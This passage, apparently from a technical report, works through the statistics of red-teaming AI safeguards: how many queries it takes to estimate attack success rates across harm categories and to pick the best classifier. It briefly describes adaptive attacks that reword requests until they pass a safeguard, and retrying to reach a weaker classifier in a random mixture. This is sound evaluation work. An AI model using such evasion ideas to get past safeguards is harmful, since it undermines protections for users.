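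The 1.44 million queries are enough to guarantee the result, but fewer may be enough. Hassidim, Kupfer and Singer (2020) describe an algorithm whose number of queries approaches (K/(2ε²)) · ln(1/δ) as the number of options grows, which has a constant four times smaller and no ln K. That result requires δ to be at least 1/K, which is 10% for ten safeguards, so it doesn't cover the developer's allowance of 0.25% per category.

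Even-Dar and colleagues had already removed the ln K with a method called median elimination. It queries all the options, discards the worse half, and repeats with a smaller error allowance and a smaller tolerance for each round. The number of queries it needs grows at the lowest possible rate, K/ε² times ln(1/δ), but the constants are very large. For ten safeguards in one category, at the same tolerance and a δ of 5%, the first round alone would take about 1.2 million queries, while equal allocation takes 48,000 in total, and equal allocation would still need fewer queries for any realistic number of safeguards.

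### Dropping safeguards early

Equal allocation spends as much on hopeless safeguards as on close contenders. Successive elimination, another method from Even-Dar and colleagues, drops the hopeless ones along the way. In one category it works like this:

1. Query every surviving safeguard once.
2. Update the observed rates, and calculate a margin within which all of them should lie from their true values.
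3. Drop every safeguard whose observed rate is at least two margins above the lowest one.
4. Repeat until only one safeguard is left.

Two margins are needed because the leader may have been lucky and the other safeguard unlucky, each by up to one margin. If the margins hold, the best safeguard never leaves. After t rounds the margin is

√( ln(cKt²/δ) / t ),

where c is a constant a little above 4. The t² pays for checking after every round. It makes the error allowance for each round shrink as 1/t², so that the allowances for all rounds together stay within δ. A tester with a tolerance can also stop when each survivor has had on the order of (1/ε²) · ln(k/δ) queries, where k is the number of survivors, and name the current leader.

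Suppose that in one category the best safeguard has a rate of 10%, a second has 15%, and the other eight have 30%. A safeguard whose rate is Δ above the best stays in the test for a number of rounds roughly proportional to 1/Δ², which is 400 for the second safeguard and 25 for each of the other eight. The best safeguard stays until the second is eliminated, so it also counts as 400. The sum is 400 + 400 + 8 × 25 = 1,000. Treating all ten as if their gap were 5 percentage points would give 4,000.

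The saving is therefore about three quarters, and the tester can't expect to do much better. Mannor and Tsitsiklis prove a lower bound of the same form, in which each safeguard whose rate is not too far from the best contributes 1/Δ², or 1/ε² if its gap Δ is smaller than the tolerance ε.

These sums leave out the logarithms and constants, which matter a lot in practice. With Even-Dar and colleagues' margin, the procedure would take roughly 108,000 queries in this example. Querying all ten safeguards until the same rule separated the last two would take about 450,000, so elimination saves about three quarters of the queries. But equal allocation with a tolerance of 5 points needs only 48,000. The full procedure takes more because it uses wide margins, which let it work without a tolerance or advance knowledge of the gaps.

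A developer who has already settled on a tolerance can do better with a single check partway through. In the running example, allowing for two looks at each of the 200 cells turns the logarithm into ln(16,000). The first look comes after 1,937 queries per cell, when the margin is 5 points, and the second after 7,745, when it is 2.5 points. If every category has the pattern above, the eight safeguards at 30% leave at the first look. Each category then takes

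8 × 1,937 + 2 × 7,745 = 30,986 queries,

and all twenty take about 620,000, which is 43% of the cost of equal allocation. If the safeguards are so close together that none leaves early, the total is 1.55 million, or 8% more than without the extra look. That is a good bet unless the developer has reason to think that her candidates are nearly identical, as two settings of one classifier might be.

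### Why unrelated categories add up

Elimination saves queries within a category, but each additional category still requires its own queries. Wu and colleagues prove that this is unavoidable when categories are unrelated, even if the tester only wants to estimate one safeguard's rates.

Their proof assigns the safeguard's rate in each category by tossing a fair coin. The rate is 50% + 2ε for heads and 50% − 2ε for tails, which means 60% or 40% if ε is 5 points. Any estimate that is accurate to within ε reveals how the coin landed. Suppose the tester makes n queries in all. Then some category receives no more than n/M of them on average. The coin for that category was tossed independently of the others, so queries elsewhere are no help in guessing it. By the argument about two worlds, the tester needs on the order of 1/ε² queries in that category. So n/M must be at least of that order, and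 the total at least of the order of

M/ε².

Testing each category separately, with a union bound, takes on the order of (M/ε²) · ln(M/δ) queries, so an ideal method could reduce that number by at most the logarithmic factor and a constant factor. Wu and colleagues show in the same paper that overlapping categories can require fewer queries, and that in some kinds of system no feasible number of queries can rule out every rare failure.

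The proof concerns one safeguard, but the same reasoning applies to choosing among K. If weapons and fraud are unrelated, querying about fraud can't reduce the number of queries a tester needs to find the best safeguard for weapons. If it could, she could replace the fraud results with output from a random number generator and get the same reduction, which is impossible because made-up results contain no information about weapons. She therefore faces M separate best-arm problems, each subject to Mannor and Tsitsiklis's lower bound, and the total number of queries grows at least as fast as KM/ε².

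Estimating only the safeguard's rate in its worst category is no easier than estimating the rates in all twenty, even though it is a single number. Wu and colleagues remark on this, but their coin-toss construction doesn't quite show it. With twenty fair coins, the chance that none lands heads is about one in a million, so the tester could guess that the worst rate is 60% without making any queries.

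The argument works with a different set of worlds, in which the rate is 40% in every category, except that it may be 60% in one unknown category. To be confident that the worst rate is 40%, the tester has to check every category for the exception, which takes on the order of 1/ε² queries per category.

### The best worst category

Finding the safeguard with the best worst category can still take fewer queries than finding the winner in each category, because the tester doesn't need to know how badly the losing safeguards do. Wang and Scarlett use this in a form of successive elimination for what they call max-min grouped bandits. The tester keeps a list of the safeguards that could still win and, for each safeguard, a list of the categories that could still be its worst. In each round she queries only the listed categories of the listed safeguards. She drops a category when another category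 of the same safeguard is clearly worse, and drops a safeguard when its worst rate is clearly above another safeguard's worst rate.

The number of queries in a cell depends on the largest of three distances:

- from the cell's rate to the same safeguard's worst rate;
- from that worst rate to the winner's worst rate;
- from the winner's worst rate to the runner-up's.

In the invented table of four safeguards and three categories, the worst rates are 60% for A, 55% for B, 40% for C and 32% for D, so D is the best by 8 points. The distances, in percentage points, are as follows.

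| Safeguard | Weapons | Fraud | Self-harm | Sum of 1/distance² |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 50 | 28 | 40 | 23 |
| B | 23 | 43 | 23 | 43 |
| C | 26 | 22 | 8 | 192 |
| D | 8 | 8 | 8 | 469 |

The total is 727, compared with 2,052 for finding the best safeguard in each of the three categories by ordinary elimination. The second figure is higher mostly because A leads C by only 4 points on weapons. That comparison doesn't matter under the worst-category criterion, because neither A nor C has its worst result on weapons. With other rates, the advantage could shrink or disappear.

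Almost two thirds of all queries go to D, the winner. A tester can reject a safeguard because of one bad category, but to accept D she has to check that no category is worse than she thinks. Wang and Scarlett's lower bound confirms that each of D's cells needs a substantial number of queries. This fits Wu and colleagues' remark, which applies in full to the winner.

How soon the tester can reject an inferior safeguard depends on how many categories it does badly in. If it does badly in ten of twenty, five categories chosen at random will include at least one of the bad ones 98% of the time, and the tester can then reject the safeguard without testing the other fifteen. If it has only one bad category, five random choices will miss it 75% of the time, and the tester may have to go through all twenty. Wang and Scarlett's algorithm starts by querying every cell, which uses more queries than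 necessary in the first case, and they expect that better algorithms would begin with small random subsets. Their lower bound doesn't account for the queries needed to find a single bad category. The exact number of queries this goal requires is therefore still unknown.

A tester often suspects where a safeguard is weak and can begin there. If the margins allow for every cell, a wrong guess wastes queries but doesn't make the final claim less reliable.

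Wang and Scarlett also ran simulations with 100 arms in 10 groups. Elimination took considerably fewer samples than first finding each group's worst arm, and it never returned the wrong group, even with margins narrower than the theory requires. They suggest that the theoretical margins may be too cautious. That is plausible, but each setting had only 100 trials, and by the rule of three, 100 trials without an error are compatible with an error rate of almost 3%. This evidence might be enough for a developer who promises a δ of 5%, but not for one who promises 0.1%.

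A developer who can't decide between the average and the worst category could still eliminate any safeguard that a single rival beats in every category. Shahverdikondori, Badri and Kiyavash (2025) study this kind of elimination in *Best Group Identification in Multi-Objective Bandits*. In the invented table, all four safeguards would survive, since each does better than any given rival in at least one category. With twenty categories, the filter would probably remove only very poor safeguards. It would also take more queries than in their model, because one sample there measures an option on every objective, while a red-team query about fraud gives no information about weapons.

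### Why the winner's score is too good

After choosing a safeguard, the developer will want to publish its attack success rate. The rate observed during selection is likely to be too low, because picking the lowest of several observed rates favors safeguards that were lucky in testing as well as those that are good.

Suppose ten safeguards all have a true rate of 20% in some category, and the tester makes 400 queries to each. Chance typically moves each observed rate by about 2 points. The lowest of the ten will be around 17% on average, so the winner looks 3 points better than it is. Its ordinary 95% confidence interval will lie entirely below the true rate in about 22% of such tests, compared with 2.5% for a safeguard chosen in advance. If all twenty categories were like this, four or five of the published intervals would be too optimistic.

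Larger samples reduce the error. With the running example's 7,190 queries per cell, the winner among the same ten tied safeguards would look about 0.7 points too good. The 2.5-point margin used for the selection holds for all 200 cells at once, so it also covers the winner. A developer who has run the full equal allocation can therefore publish the winner's observed rate with that margin, without further testing. The ordinary interval, about 0.9 points either way, is too narrow for a safeguard picked because of its score.

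Adaptive testing adds its own bias, because it may drop a safeguard after an unlucky start and never run the later queries that would have corrected its score. Zhang, Fiez and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Metric Adaptive Experimental Design Under a Fixed Budget with Validation*, note that adaptive methods find good options quickly but make it hard to estimate accurately how good they are. For online experiments, they propose an adaptive search to pick the most promising new version, then a conventional randomized test to compare it with the current one. The company adopts the new version only if it does better on every metric, such as revenue and safety.

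For safeguards, the second phase would send fresh queries only to the winner in each category, so the number of queries depends on M instead of KM. Estimating the rates of 20 winners to within 5 points, with a 5% chance that any estimate is off by more, takes 1,337 queries per category, or 26,740 in all. A margin of 2.5 points takes 5,348 per category, or about 107,000. Even the larger sample adds only 7% to the 1.44 million queries used for selection. Comparing each winner with the safeguard already in use, as Zhang and colleagues would, requires querying both, so this phase would need at least twice as many queries.

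Validation matters most to a developer who chose a safeguard using few queries. She may be unable to certify that her choice is the best, but a fresh sample still gives her an unbiased estimate of the performance of the safeguard she will deploy.

If the developer wants to certify both the choice and the rate, the two error probabilities add up, so allowing 5% for each makes 10% overall. Allowing 2.5% for each keeps the total at 5% but raises the number of queries needed for selection by about 8%. The fresh sample also has to remain a final test. If the winner does badly and the developer tries the runner-up on the same terms, she is selecting again, and the next good score may also be partly luck.

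## Theory: reusing queries across categories and safeguards

The running example needs 1.44 million queries if each query fills only one cell of the table. But a prompt that belongs to two harm categories counts toward both, and if the tester can run several safeguards on the same prompt and response, one query gives a result for each safeguard.

### Prompts that belong to several categories

Suppose that phishing prompts make up 40% of a fraud test and 80% of a cybercrime test. A tester draws 500 prompts from each test and sends all 1,000 to one safeguard. About 600 of them will be phishing prompts. She can estimate both rates from this one sample, as the invented results below show.

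| Kind of prompt | Queries | Harmful responses | Weight for fraud | Weight for cybercrime |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Phishing | 600 | 180 | 0.67 | 1.33 |
| Other fraud | 300 | 30 | 2 | 0 |
| Other cybercrime | 100 | 50 | 0 | 2 |

Phishing makes up 60% of the sample but only 40% of the fraud list, so she weights each phishing result by 40/60 when estimating the fraud rate. She then adds up the weighted harmful responses and divides by 1,000, which gives 18% for fraud and 34% for cybercrime. Testing the two lists separately would give the same estimates on average.

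Statisticians call this importance weighting. If category m's test produces prompt z with probability P_m(z), and the tester's own sampling produces it with probability q(z), the prompt's weight is P_m(z)/q(z). The weighted average is correct on average for any safeguard, provided that q can produce every prompt in the category. Importance sampling of rare harmful responses, described earlier, applies the same idea to responses instead of prompts.

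However, a few heavily weighted prompts can dominate the estimate. The average squared weight measures the severity of this problem and equals 1 + χ²(P_m‖q), where χ² is a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. In the example, it is 1.47 for both categories. The 1,000 shared queries therefore provide about as much information on each list as 680 direct queries would, whereas splitting them would have provided 500 for each.

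Wu and colleagues choose the sampling distribution q that makes the largest of the M divergences as small as possible. They call the resulting value the χ²-radius:

V = min over q of max over m of χ²(P_m‖q).

They prove that a tester can estimate one safeguard's rate in all M categories to within ε, with error probability δ, using on the order of

(1 + V) · ln(M/δ) / ε²

queries. All the prompts come from q, and the tester reweights the results once for each category. Because the weights can be large, a plain average might be thrown off by a few results. She therefore divides the queries into blocks, averages each block, and takes the median of the block averages. With at least 8(1 + V)/ε² queries in a block, its average misses by more than ε at most one time in eight. The median can miss only if at least half the blocks do, and the chance of that shrinks exponentially with the number of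 blocks. A number of blocks proportional to ln(M/δ) makes the chance of error at most δ/M per category, and the union bound covers all M.

With 20 categories that have no prompts in common, the best q is an equal mixture of the 20 lists. Each prompt then has a weight of 20 for its own category and 0 for the others, so 1 + V = 20 and the tester saves no queries. If V were 3, 1 + V would be 4 and the tester would need a fifth as many queries.

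A simple model shows how much overlap that takes. Suppose every category draws a share s of its prompts from one common pool, in the same proportions, and the rest from a list of its own. Choosing q as well as possible gives

1 + V = (s + (1 − s)√M)².

| Share of prompts from the common pool | 1 + V for 20 categories | Reduction in queries |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 20 | none |
| 10% | 17.0 | 1.2-fold |
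| 50% | 7.5 | 2.7-fold |
| 71% | 4.0 | 5-fold |
| 90% | 1.8 | 11-fold |

So a fivefold saving requires about 71% of each category's prompts to be common to all twenty.

The reduction in queries also depends on the constants. In the running example, every rate must be accurate to within 2.5 points. With V at 3 and the block size from the proof, covering all 200 cells would take 15 blocks of 51,200 queries, or 768,000 per safeguard, compared with 143,800 for testing the 20 categories separately. The developer can do much better when no weight is very large. In the common-pool model with s at 71%, the largest weight is about 9. She can then count a harmful response as +½ and a harmless one as −½ before weighting, add ½ back to the average, and use Bernstein's inequality, which accounts for the variance. This takes about 30,000 queries per safeguard, which is nearly the full fivefold reduction.

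### Do harm categories overlap?

Attack styles recur across categories. A red-teamer may put the same role-playing story around requests for a bomb recipe and a fake invoice. But the χ²-radius depends on the complete prompts, which are different. If every category used the same hundred attack templates with its own requests, no two categories would share a prompt, and V would be 19.

The developer would have to assume something about the safeguard to benefit from the shared templates, for example that its response depends on the template and not on the request. Two categories with the same mix of templates would then have the same attack success rate, so there would be little left to measure. The UK AI Security Institute's experience with biological misuse, described earlier, suggests that this assumption is false. Weaker assumptions about common patterns in performance require a different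 kind of theory.

Real overlap is more likely when the boundaries between harm categories are unclear. Phishing can count as fraud or cybercrime, and a question about lethal doses can count as self-harm or poisoning. If the categories apply different standards of harm, the tester can still use one query and have the response judged under each standard. But such overlaps usually involve only two or three categories. If the 20 categories formed ten pairs with identical prompts within each pair, the total would fall by half, but the list could then be merged into ten categories.

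Importance weighting is more useful within a category. Suppose a developer wants to know a safeguard's fraud rate under 20 assumptions about who the attackers are, each with its own mix of five attack styles. Sampling the five styles equally keeps 1 + V at or below 5 for any mix, so it takes at most a quarter as many queries as 20 separate tests. The developer could also reuse the results for a twenty-first mix.

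The method requires the tester to know the probability of each prompt in each category. She knows these probabilities for a fixed list of test prompts, and if a language model writes the attacks, she may be able to calculate them from the model. A human red-teamer doesn't have them, but could still test each category separately, which only requires him to keep producing prompts. If the assumed probabilities put 2% of a category's probability on the wrong prompts, the estimated rate can be off by 2 percentage points, however many queries the tester makes.

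Wu and colleagues also prove that a protocol needs at least on the order of V/ε² queries, close to their upper bound, if no category makes any prompt vastly more probable than the protocol's own sampling does. This condition excludes cases in which V exaggerates the difficulty. Suppose that q produces 0.5% of a category's prompts only once in eight million draws. Those prompts have a weight of 40,000, and they alone raise χ² to about 200. Yet ignoring them would change the category's rate by at most half a percentage point. A tester with a 5-point tolerance can leave them out and allow for the half point, but a tester certifying a 1% limit can't. Wu and colleagues leave open whether some measure that discounts such prompts would give an exact answer.

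The factor ln(M) also can't be removed in general. In the proof, each category is a different half of the same pool of prompts, which keeps V at or below 1, and the safeguard is slightly weaker on one category's half. Identifying that category takes on the order of ln(M)/ε² queries, because each response carries very little information.

### Replaying prompts on every safeguard

Queries can be reused across safeguards even when the categories don't overlap. In the running example, all ten safeguards are classifiers that can protect the same model. The developer can send a prompt to the unprotected model, record the response, and have it judged for harm once. She then runs the ten safeguards on the recorded prompt and response. A safeguard has failed if it lets through an exchange with a harmful response.

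Each recorded exchange therefore contributes to ten estimates, one for each safeguard. The developer still needs 7,190 exchanges per category for the same margins, because all 200 estimates have to be accurate. But she can reuse them for all ten safeguards, so the total is 143,800 exchanges instead of 1,438,000. The ten estimates in a category are now dependent because they come from the same prompts, but the union bound doesn't require independence. If an output classifier interrupts a response, the judge should assess only the part that the user would have seen.

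The saving in queries is smaller or absent when safeguards change the model's responses. Refusal training produces a different model, so testers have to run each prompt again and a judge has to assess the new answer. Reusing the prompts saves the work of writing new ones, but each safeguard still needs its own queries.

Even then, using the same prompts makes comparisons more precise. Suppose two safeguards have rates of 20% and 25%. With separate random prompts, the difference between one result from each has a variance of 0.35. With the same prompts, only those on which the safeguards disagree contribute to the difference. If they disagree on 15% of prompts, the variance is 0.15, and if they disagree on 5%, it is 0.05. This reduces the number of prompts the tester needs by a factor of two to seven, if she uses a statistical bound that takes the variance into account, unlike Hoeffding's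 inequality.

Two settings of one classifier are an extreme case. The strict setting blocks everything that the lenient one blocks, so it can't have a higher attack success rate on the recorded exchanges. The developer then only has to check whether the lenient setting comes within the tolerance. If it does, the developer may prefer it because it refuses fewer harmless requests.

Replay is valid when the prompts don't depend on how the safeguard responds. A fixed list of prompts satisfies this, and so does a program that generates prompts at random, but an adaptive attack doesn't. If a red-teamer keeps rewording each request until it gets past safeguard A, the final prompts succeed against A every time. Suppose safeguard B has the same 10% failure rate as A, but its failures are unrelated to A's. The final prompts would succeed against B only 10% of the time, making B look far safer than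 it is. Replaying the failed attempts too doesn't solve the problem, because an attacker facing B would have seen different responses and tried different prompts.

A replayed attack that succeeds against B still reveals a real failure of B, so a developer can use old attacks to find weaknesses in a new safeguard. But if they all fail, she has learned little about how well a new adaptive attack would work.

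In principle, a tester could use importance weighting to estimate B's performance from an automated attack on A. She would weight each campaign by the probability that the program would have sent the same prompts to B, divided by the probability that it would send them to A. But she would need B's responses at every step to compute this weight, which is the product of the weights for each step. If the square of each step's weight averaged 1.5, independently of the other steps, the square of the weight for a ten-step campaign would average 1.5¹⁰, or about 58. The tester would then need roughly 58 times as many campaigns, so attacking B directly would take fewer queries.

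### Multi-distribution learning

Learning theorists have studied a closely related problem called multi-distribution learning. A learner has a set of candidate classifiers and can draw labelled examples from M populations. She wants a classifier whose error rate in its worst population is within ε of the lowest worst-population error rate among the candidates. If the populations are harm categories and the candidates are safeguards, this is the worst-category claim. She can use each example to score every candidate, just as a red-teamer can use one recorded exchange to score every safeguard.

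Most methods work like a game between a learner and an adversary:

1. Give every category the same weight.
2. Find the candidate with the lowest weighted average failure rate.
3. Estimate this candidate's rate in each category, and increase the weights of the categories where it fails most.
4. Repeat many times, and give as the answer a random choice among all the candidates picked along the way.

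If the chosen candidates keep failing in one category, that category's weight grows until the learner picks candidates that handle it. Over many rounds, no category does badly on average.

The cost depends on the variety of the candidates, which learning theory measures by their Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, d. This is the largest number of examples on which the candidates can produce every possible pattern of yes-or-no verdicts. Zhang, Zhan and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Multi-Distribution Learning*, prove that, up to logarithmic factors, the problem takes on the order of

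(d + M)/ε²

examples. Peng (2023), in *The sample complexity of multi-distribution learning*, independently reached almost the same bound by a different route. By contrast, as Peng notes, estimating every candidate's error in every population takes on the order of dM/ε². The adaptive methods need less because they never fill in the whole table. They concentrate on the categories that are hard for the current candidates.

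Zhang and colleagues' method reuses the examples from earlier rounds instead of drawing new ones each time. This is safe because the sample is large enough for the estimates to be accurate for every candidate and every weighting at once. In the running example, the developer's margins also hold for all her cells at once, so she can reuse her recorded exchanges as often as she likes to compare the ten safeguards. But if she studies the failures and builds an eleventh safeguard to fix them, the guarantee doesn't cover it, so she needs new prompts.

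The bound of (d + M)/ε² allows the answer to be a random mixture of candidates. Zhang and colleagues show that requiring a single candidate can raise the number of queries to the order of dM/ε². In their proof, all but one of the candidates do badly in just one category each, so the learner has to check category by category to find the good one. A mixture avoids this work because it averages out the weaknesses. If 20 candidates each have an excess failure rate of 40 points in a different category, choosing among them at random gives an excess of only 2 points in each category.

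With ten safeguards, d is at most 3, because producing every pattern of verdicts on four examples would take 16 safeguards. For d = 3 and M = 20, ignoring constants and logarithms, the number of queries scales with d + M = 23 if a mixture is allowed and with dM = 60 otherwise.

The difference is smaller still for a finite list of K candidates. Zhang and colleagues cite an earlier adaptive method that needs on the order of (ln K + M ln(M/δ))/ε² queries for M categories, while a union bound over all the cells gives M ln(KM/δ)/ε². With K at 10, M at 20 and δ at 5%, the numerators are 122 and 166, so the adaptive method needs about a quarter fewer queries. With a million candidates it would need about two thirds fewer, because the union bound multiplies ln K by M, and that term would then be a large part of its total.

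The constants reverse the comparison. In the running example, the first round of Zhang and colleagues' algorithm alone would take about four trillion examples with their settings. Their lower bound for choosing a single candidate is dM/(240,000ε²), which is a tenth of one query for ten safeguards. The theorem doesn't strictly apply to so few safeguards, because with 20 categories it requires d to be about 10 or more, which takes at least a thousand candidates. These results describe how the number of queries grows for very large classes of candidates. A developer with ten safeguards gains far more from replaying recorded exchanges than from looking for a mixture.

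### Would a developer want a mixture?

A mixture of safeguards sends each request to one of them at random. In the invented table of four safeguards, D had the lowest worst-category rate, at 32%. Using A for one request in eleven and D for the rest reduces that rate to 30.9%, the lowest any mixture can reach. The mixture helps because A does better than D on self-harm but worse on fraud.

This small gain disappears if attackers can retry. Suppose the model and both classifiers, A and D, are deterministic. A lets through 60% of fraud prompts. An attacker who sends one of these prompts 25 times has a 91% chance of reaching A at least once. With enough repetition, at least 60% of fraud prompts would get through the mixture, compared with 28% for D alone. The developer could assign each user permanently to one safeguard, but attackers could open more accounts.

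The averaged rate is a sensible measure for a spam filter when senders don't learn from individual results. For safeguards, developers and inspectors will usually want one specific arrangement.

### How many batches a campaign needs

Adaptive methods assume that the tester can revise her plan based on the results, perhaps after every query. Red-teaming campaigns often run in a few batches, since testers have to write prompts, collect responses and have them judged. Haghtalab, Montasser and Qiao study how the number of examples needed depends on the number of batches, which they call rounds, in *Sample-Adaptivity Tradeoff in On-Demand Sampling* (2025).

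Their results are clearest when some candidate makes no errors in any population. The number of examples then grows with 1/ε instead of 1/ε², for the same reason that a test with no failures can support a low limit with relatively few queries. A single batch requires on the order of dM/ε examples. Three batches require about (d√M + M)/ε, and about ln M batches reach the minimum, (d + M)/ε. For d = 3 and M = 20, the numerators are 60, 33 and 23, so most of the possible reduction comes from the first few batches.

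They also prove that r batches can't avoid a factor of roughly M^(1/r). To follow the argument for two batches, suppose that 89 of 100 categories take 100 examples each to settle, ten take 1,000 each, and one takes 10,000. The tester doesn't know which is which, and can't tell from a sample that is too small for a category how much larger it should have been.

With three batches, she can give 100 examples to every category, then 1,000 to each of the 11 that are still unsettled, and finally 10,000 to the last one, for a total of 31,000. With two batches, she has to skip a step. If she starts with 100 everywhere, she then has to give 10,000 to each of the remaining 11, for a total of 120,000. If she starts with 1,000 everywhere and then gives 10,000 to the last one, the total is 110,000.

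This result is hard to apply to safeguards for two reasons. The three-batch method outputs a majority vote of several candidates, so the developer would have to run several classifiers on each request. It also assumes that some candidate never fails, which is unrealistic for safeguards.

Without a perfect candidate, much less is known. Zhang and colleagues' algorithm takes on the order of ln(M)/ε² rounds, which is about 1,200 in the running example before constants. Haghtalab and colleagues reduce this to about √M, up to logarithmic factors, with nearly the same number of examples. Their method initially collects more examples than it needs and keeps adjusting the category weights on the existing data. It collects a new batch only when some weights have grown too large for the existing data to support the next estimate. They also prove that methods of this general type can't finish in a handful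 of rounds when M is large and ε is small. It is an open question whether some other method could.

The developer in the running example can plan her batches with simpler tools. Once she replays every exchange on all ten safeguards, dropping a losing safeguard early no longer saves queries, because the close contenders still need the same exchanges. But she can stop testing a whole category as soon as it has a clear winner. With the two-look plan described earlier, she collects 1,937 exchanges in each category and continues to 7,745 only where the winner is still in doubt. If half of the categories are settled at the first look, the total is 96,820 exchanges, about a third fewer than the 143,800 needed with a single batch. If none are, the two-look plan needs 8% more exchanges than a single batch.

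## Theory: safeguards with a common pattern of performance across categories

A tester needs separate queries for each cell if she can't replay recorded exchanges and her categories share few prompts. She may still need fewer queries if the true rates follow a common pattern, because a result in one cell is then evidence about others. Theorists assume such a pattern and calculate how many queries it saves, but only measurements can show whether real safeguards follow one.

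### One component that is best everywhere

*On the Sample Complexity of Representation Learning in Multi-task Bandits* (Russo and Proutiere, 2022) considers options with two components. It assumes that the best first component is the same in every category, while the best second component may vary. In the running example, the first component would be the classifier (G = 5) and the second its setting (H = 2), so K = G × H = 10. The best safeguard in each of the 20 categories would then use the same classifier. The other four classifiers can rank in any order, and that order can differ between categories.

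Their algorithm, OSRL-SC, has two phases:

1. Find the best classifier, using evidence from all the categories.
2. In each category, compare only the settings of that classifier.

The first phase has to consider all G × H safeguards, but it doesn't have to test each of them in every category. At worst it costs about as much as finding the best safeguard in a single category. The second phase compares H settings in each of M categories. Leaving out logarithms, the total therefore grows as

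H(G + M) instead of HGM.

In the running example, this is 2 × (5 + 20) = 50 cells instead of 200. The number of cells falls by a factor of GM/(G + M), which is always less than G. With five classifiers, the reduction is less than fivefold however many categories the developer has, because each new category needs its own comparison of settings.

The first phase can take even fewer queries than it would with one category, because the tester can rule out each classifier in the category where it does worst. Russo and Proutiere simulated this with two categories, three first components and two second components. With the best first component, the success rates are 50% and 45%, depending on the second component. In the first category, one rival achieves 35% and 33%, and the other only 10% and 5%. In the second category, the two rivals' rates are swapped. OSRL-SC repeatedly calculates which allocation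 of samples would settle the question fastest if its current estimates were correct, and samples whatever is furthest behind that allocation. In each category, it gave the clearly worse rival about seven times as many samples as the closer one.

With δ at 5%, OSRL-SC took 22,672 samples on average to solve both categories, while a standard algorithm took 27,735 to solve one, chosen at random. The standard algorithm used the stopping threshold that suited it better, so the comparison doesn't favor OSRL-SC in that respect. But 84% of OSRL-SC's samples went to the second phase, where it had to tell 50% from 45% separately in each category, which a common best component doesn't make easier.

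The H(G + M) formula also applies only in the limit of very small δ. At ordinary values of δ, the stopping threshold of the first phase still includes a term for each of the HGM cells. In the running example, after 100 queries in each cell, the algorithm would need about 2,300 units of evidence to stop, compared with a theoretical minimum of 2.65 units for a δ of 5%.

A developer could get most of the benefit from a simpler plan. She picks one category as a pilot, tests all ten safeguards there by equal allocation, and keeps the winning classifier. She then compares its two settings in all 20 categories. With half of the 5% error allowance for each step, the plan takes

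10 × 5,348 + 40 × 6,457 = 311,760 queries,

compared with 1,438,000 without the assumption.

This plan works only if the best classifier leads the others in the pilot category by more than the tolerance, here 5 points. Suppose classifier B trails classifier A by 2 points on fraud and by 30 on weapons. B is an acceptable choice for fraud, so a tester who uses fraud as her pilot might pick it and then use it for weapons too. The assumption covers only the exact best classifier, so it doesn't guarantee that one nearly as good in the pilot category will be nearly as good in the others.

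The saving also shrinks to 10% if the developer can replay recorded exchanges on all ten safeguards, because she already needs only 143,800 exchanges in that case and the assumption reduces the number to 129,140. Strict and lenient settings are a poor second component anyway, since the strict setting can't have the higher attack success rate. The method would suit, for example, five models with different refusal training, each with two system prompts (standing instructions to the model). Each of these ten combinations needs its own queries, and either prompt might work better in a given category.

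### A few hidden qualities

A more flexible assumption is that a few hidden qualities of a safeguard explain its failure rates in all categories. One might be how well it handles role-playing attacks, and another how well it handles technical questions. A safeguard that fails on 10% of role-playing attacks and 40% of technical questions would have a failure rate of 25% in a category split evenly between the two, and 16% in a category that is four-fifths role-playing.

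Du, Huang and Sun (2023), in *Multi-task Representation Learning for Pure Exploration in Linear Bandits*, study a general form of this idea. The tester describes each safeguard by a list x of d known numbers, called features. Its rate in category m is

p(x, m) = xᵀθ_m, where θ_m = B w_m.

The same matrix B turns the d features into k hidden scores for every category. The vector w_m contains the k weights on those scores for category m. The tester knows k but has to learn B and the weights.

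If she can tell her safeguards apart but knows nothing else about them, each gets its own feature, and d equals K. The assumption then means that the table of rates has rank k. With ten safeguards, 20 categories and two hidden qualities, 56 numbers would determine all 200 rates.

Du and colleagues' algorithm is called DouExpDes, for "double experimental design". An experimental design is a plan for dividing the queries among the options so that the results are as informative as possible. The algorithm uses one design to learn B and another to choose the best option in each category:

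1. Choose an allocation that leaves no combination of features poorly measured. Statisticians call this an E-optimal design.
2. Use it in every category, and estimate θ_m from the results. Each estimate may be very noisy, but averaging the products θ_mθ_mᵀ over all the categories cancels much of the noise. The k strongest directions in this average provide an estimate of B.
3. Compute the k hidden scores of each safeguard. For each category, choose a second allocation that makes the predicted differences between the remaining safeguards as precise as possible. This is called a G-optimal design.
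4. Make those queries, estimate the k weights of the category, and drop every safeguard whose predicted performance is clearly below the best.
5. Repeat with a stricter threshold until each category has one safeguard left.

Step 2 corrects for noise, assuming that the noise has the same known variance everywhere. Yes-or-no results don't satisfy this assumption, because their variance depends on the rate. A tester could avoid the problem by multiplying estimates from two separate batches of queries, as Du and colleagues do in another algorithm in the same paper. That algorithm learns which option to use in each context when performance varies with a random context, which here could be the request.

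Up to logarithmic factors, DouExpDes takes at most on the order of

(Mk/Δ²) · ln(1/δ) + ρ² d k⁴ L_x² L_w² D · ln⁴(1/δ)

queries. Δ is the smallest gap between the best safeguard and any other in the same category. The first term is the cost of solving M problems with k dimensions each, which the tester would have to pay even if she knew B. The second is the cost of learning B. It doesn't contain M, because she learns B only once for all the categories.

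In the second term, ρ is the largest remaining uncertainty under the first design and grows in proportion to d. L_x and L_w bound the sizes of the features and weights. D is the larger of 1/Δ² and L_x⁴/ω², where ω measures how well the second design covers the hidden dimensions and shrinks as 1/k. For small gaps, and with L_x and L_w set to 1, the second term is therefore about d³k⁴/Δ², ignoring logarithmic factors.

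Solving the categories separately takes on the order of Md/Δ² queries, so sharing can save at most a factor of d/k. By these formulas it starts to pay when

M > d³k⁴ / (d − k).

| Features (d) | Hidden qualities (k) | Categories needed before sharing pays |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 1 | 31 |
| 5 | 2 | 667 |
| 10 | 1 | 111 |
| 10 | 2 | 2,000 |

The running example has 20 categories, but with ten safeguards and two hidden qualities it would need 2,000. Including the powers of ln(1/δ) at a δ of 5% raises that threshold to about 54,000.

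These thresholds come from upper bounds, which may be far too pessimistic. In Du and colleagues' simulations with d = 5 and k = 2, DouExpDes took fewer samples than a leading method that solved each category separately, even with only 50 to 230 categories, well below the 667 in the table. Its advantage grew with the number of categories.

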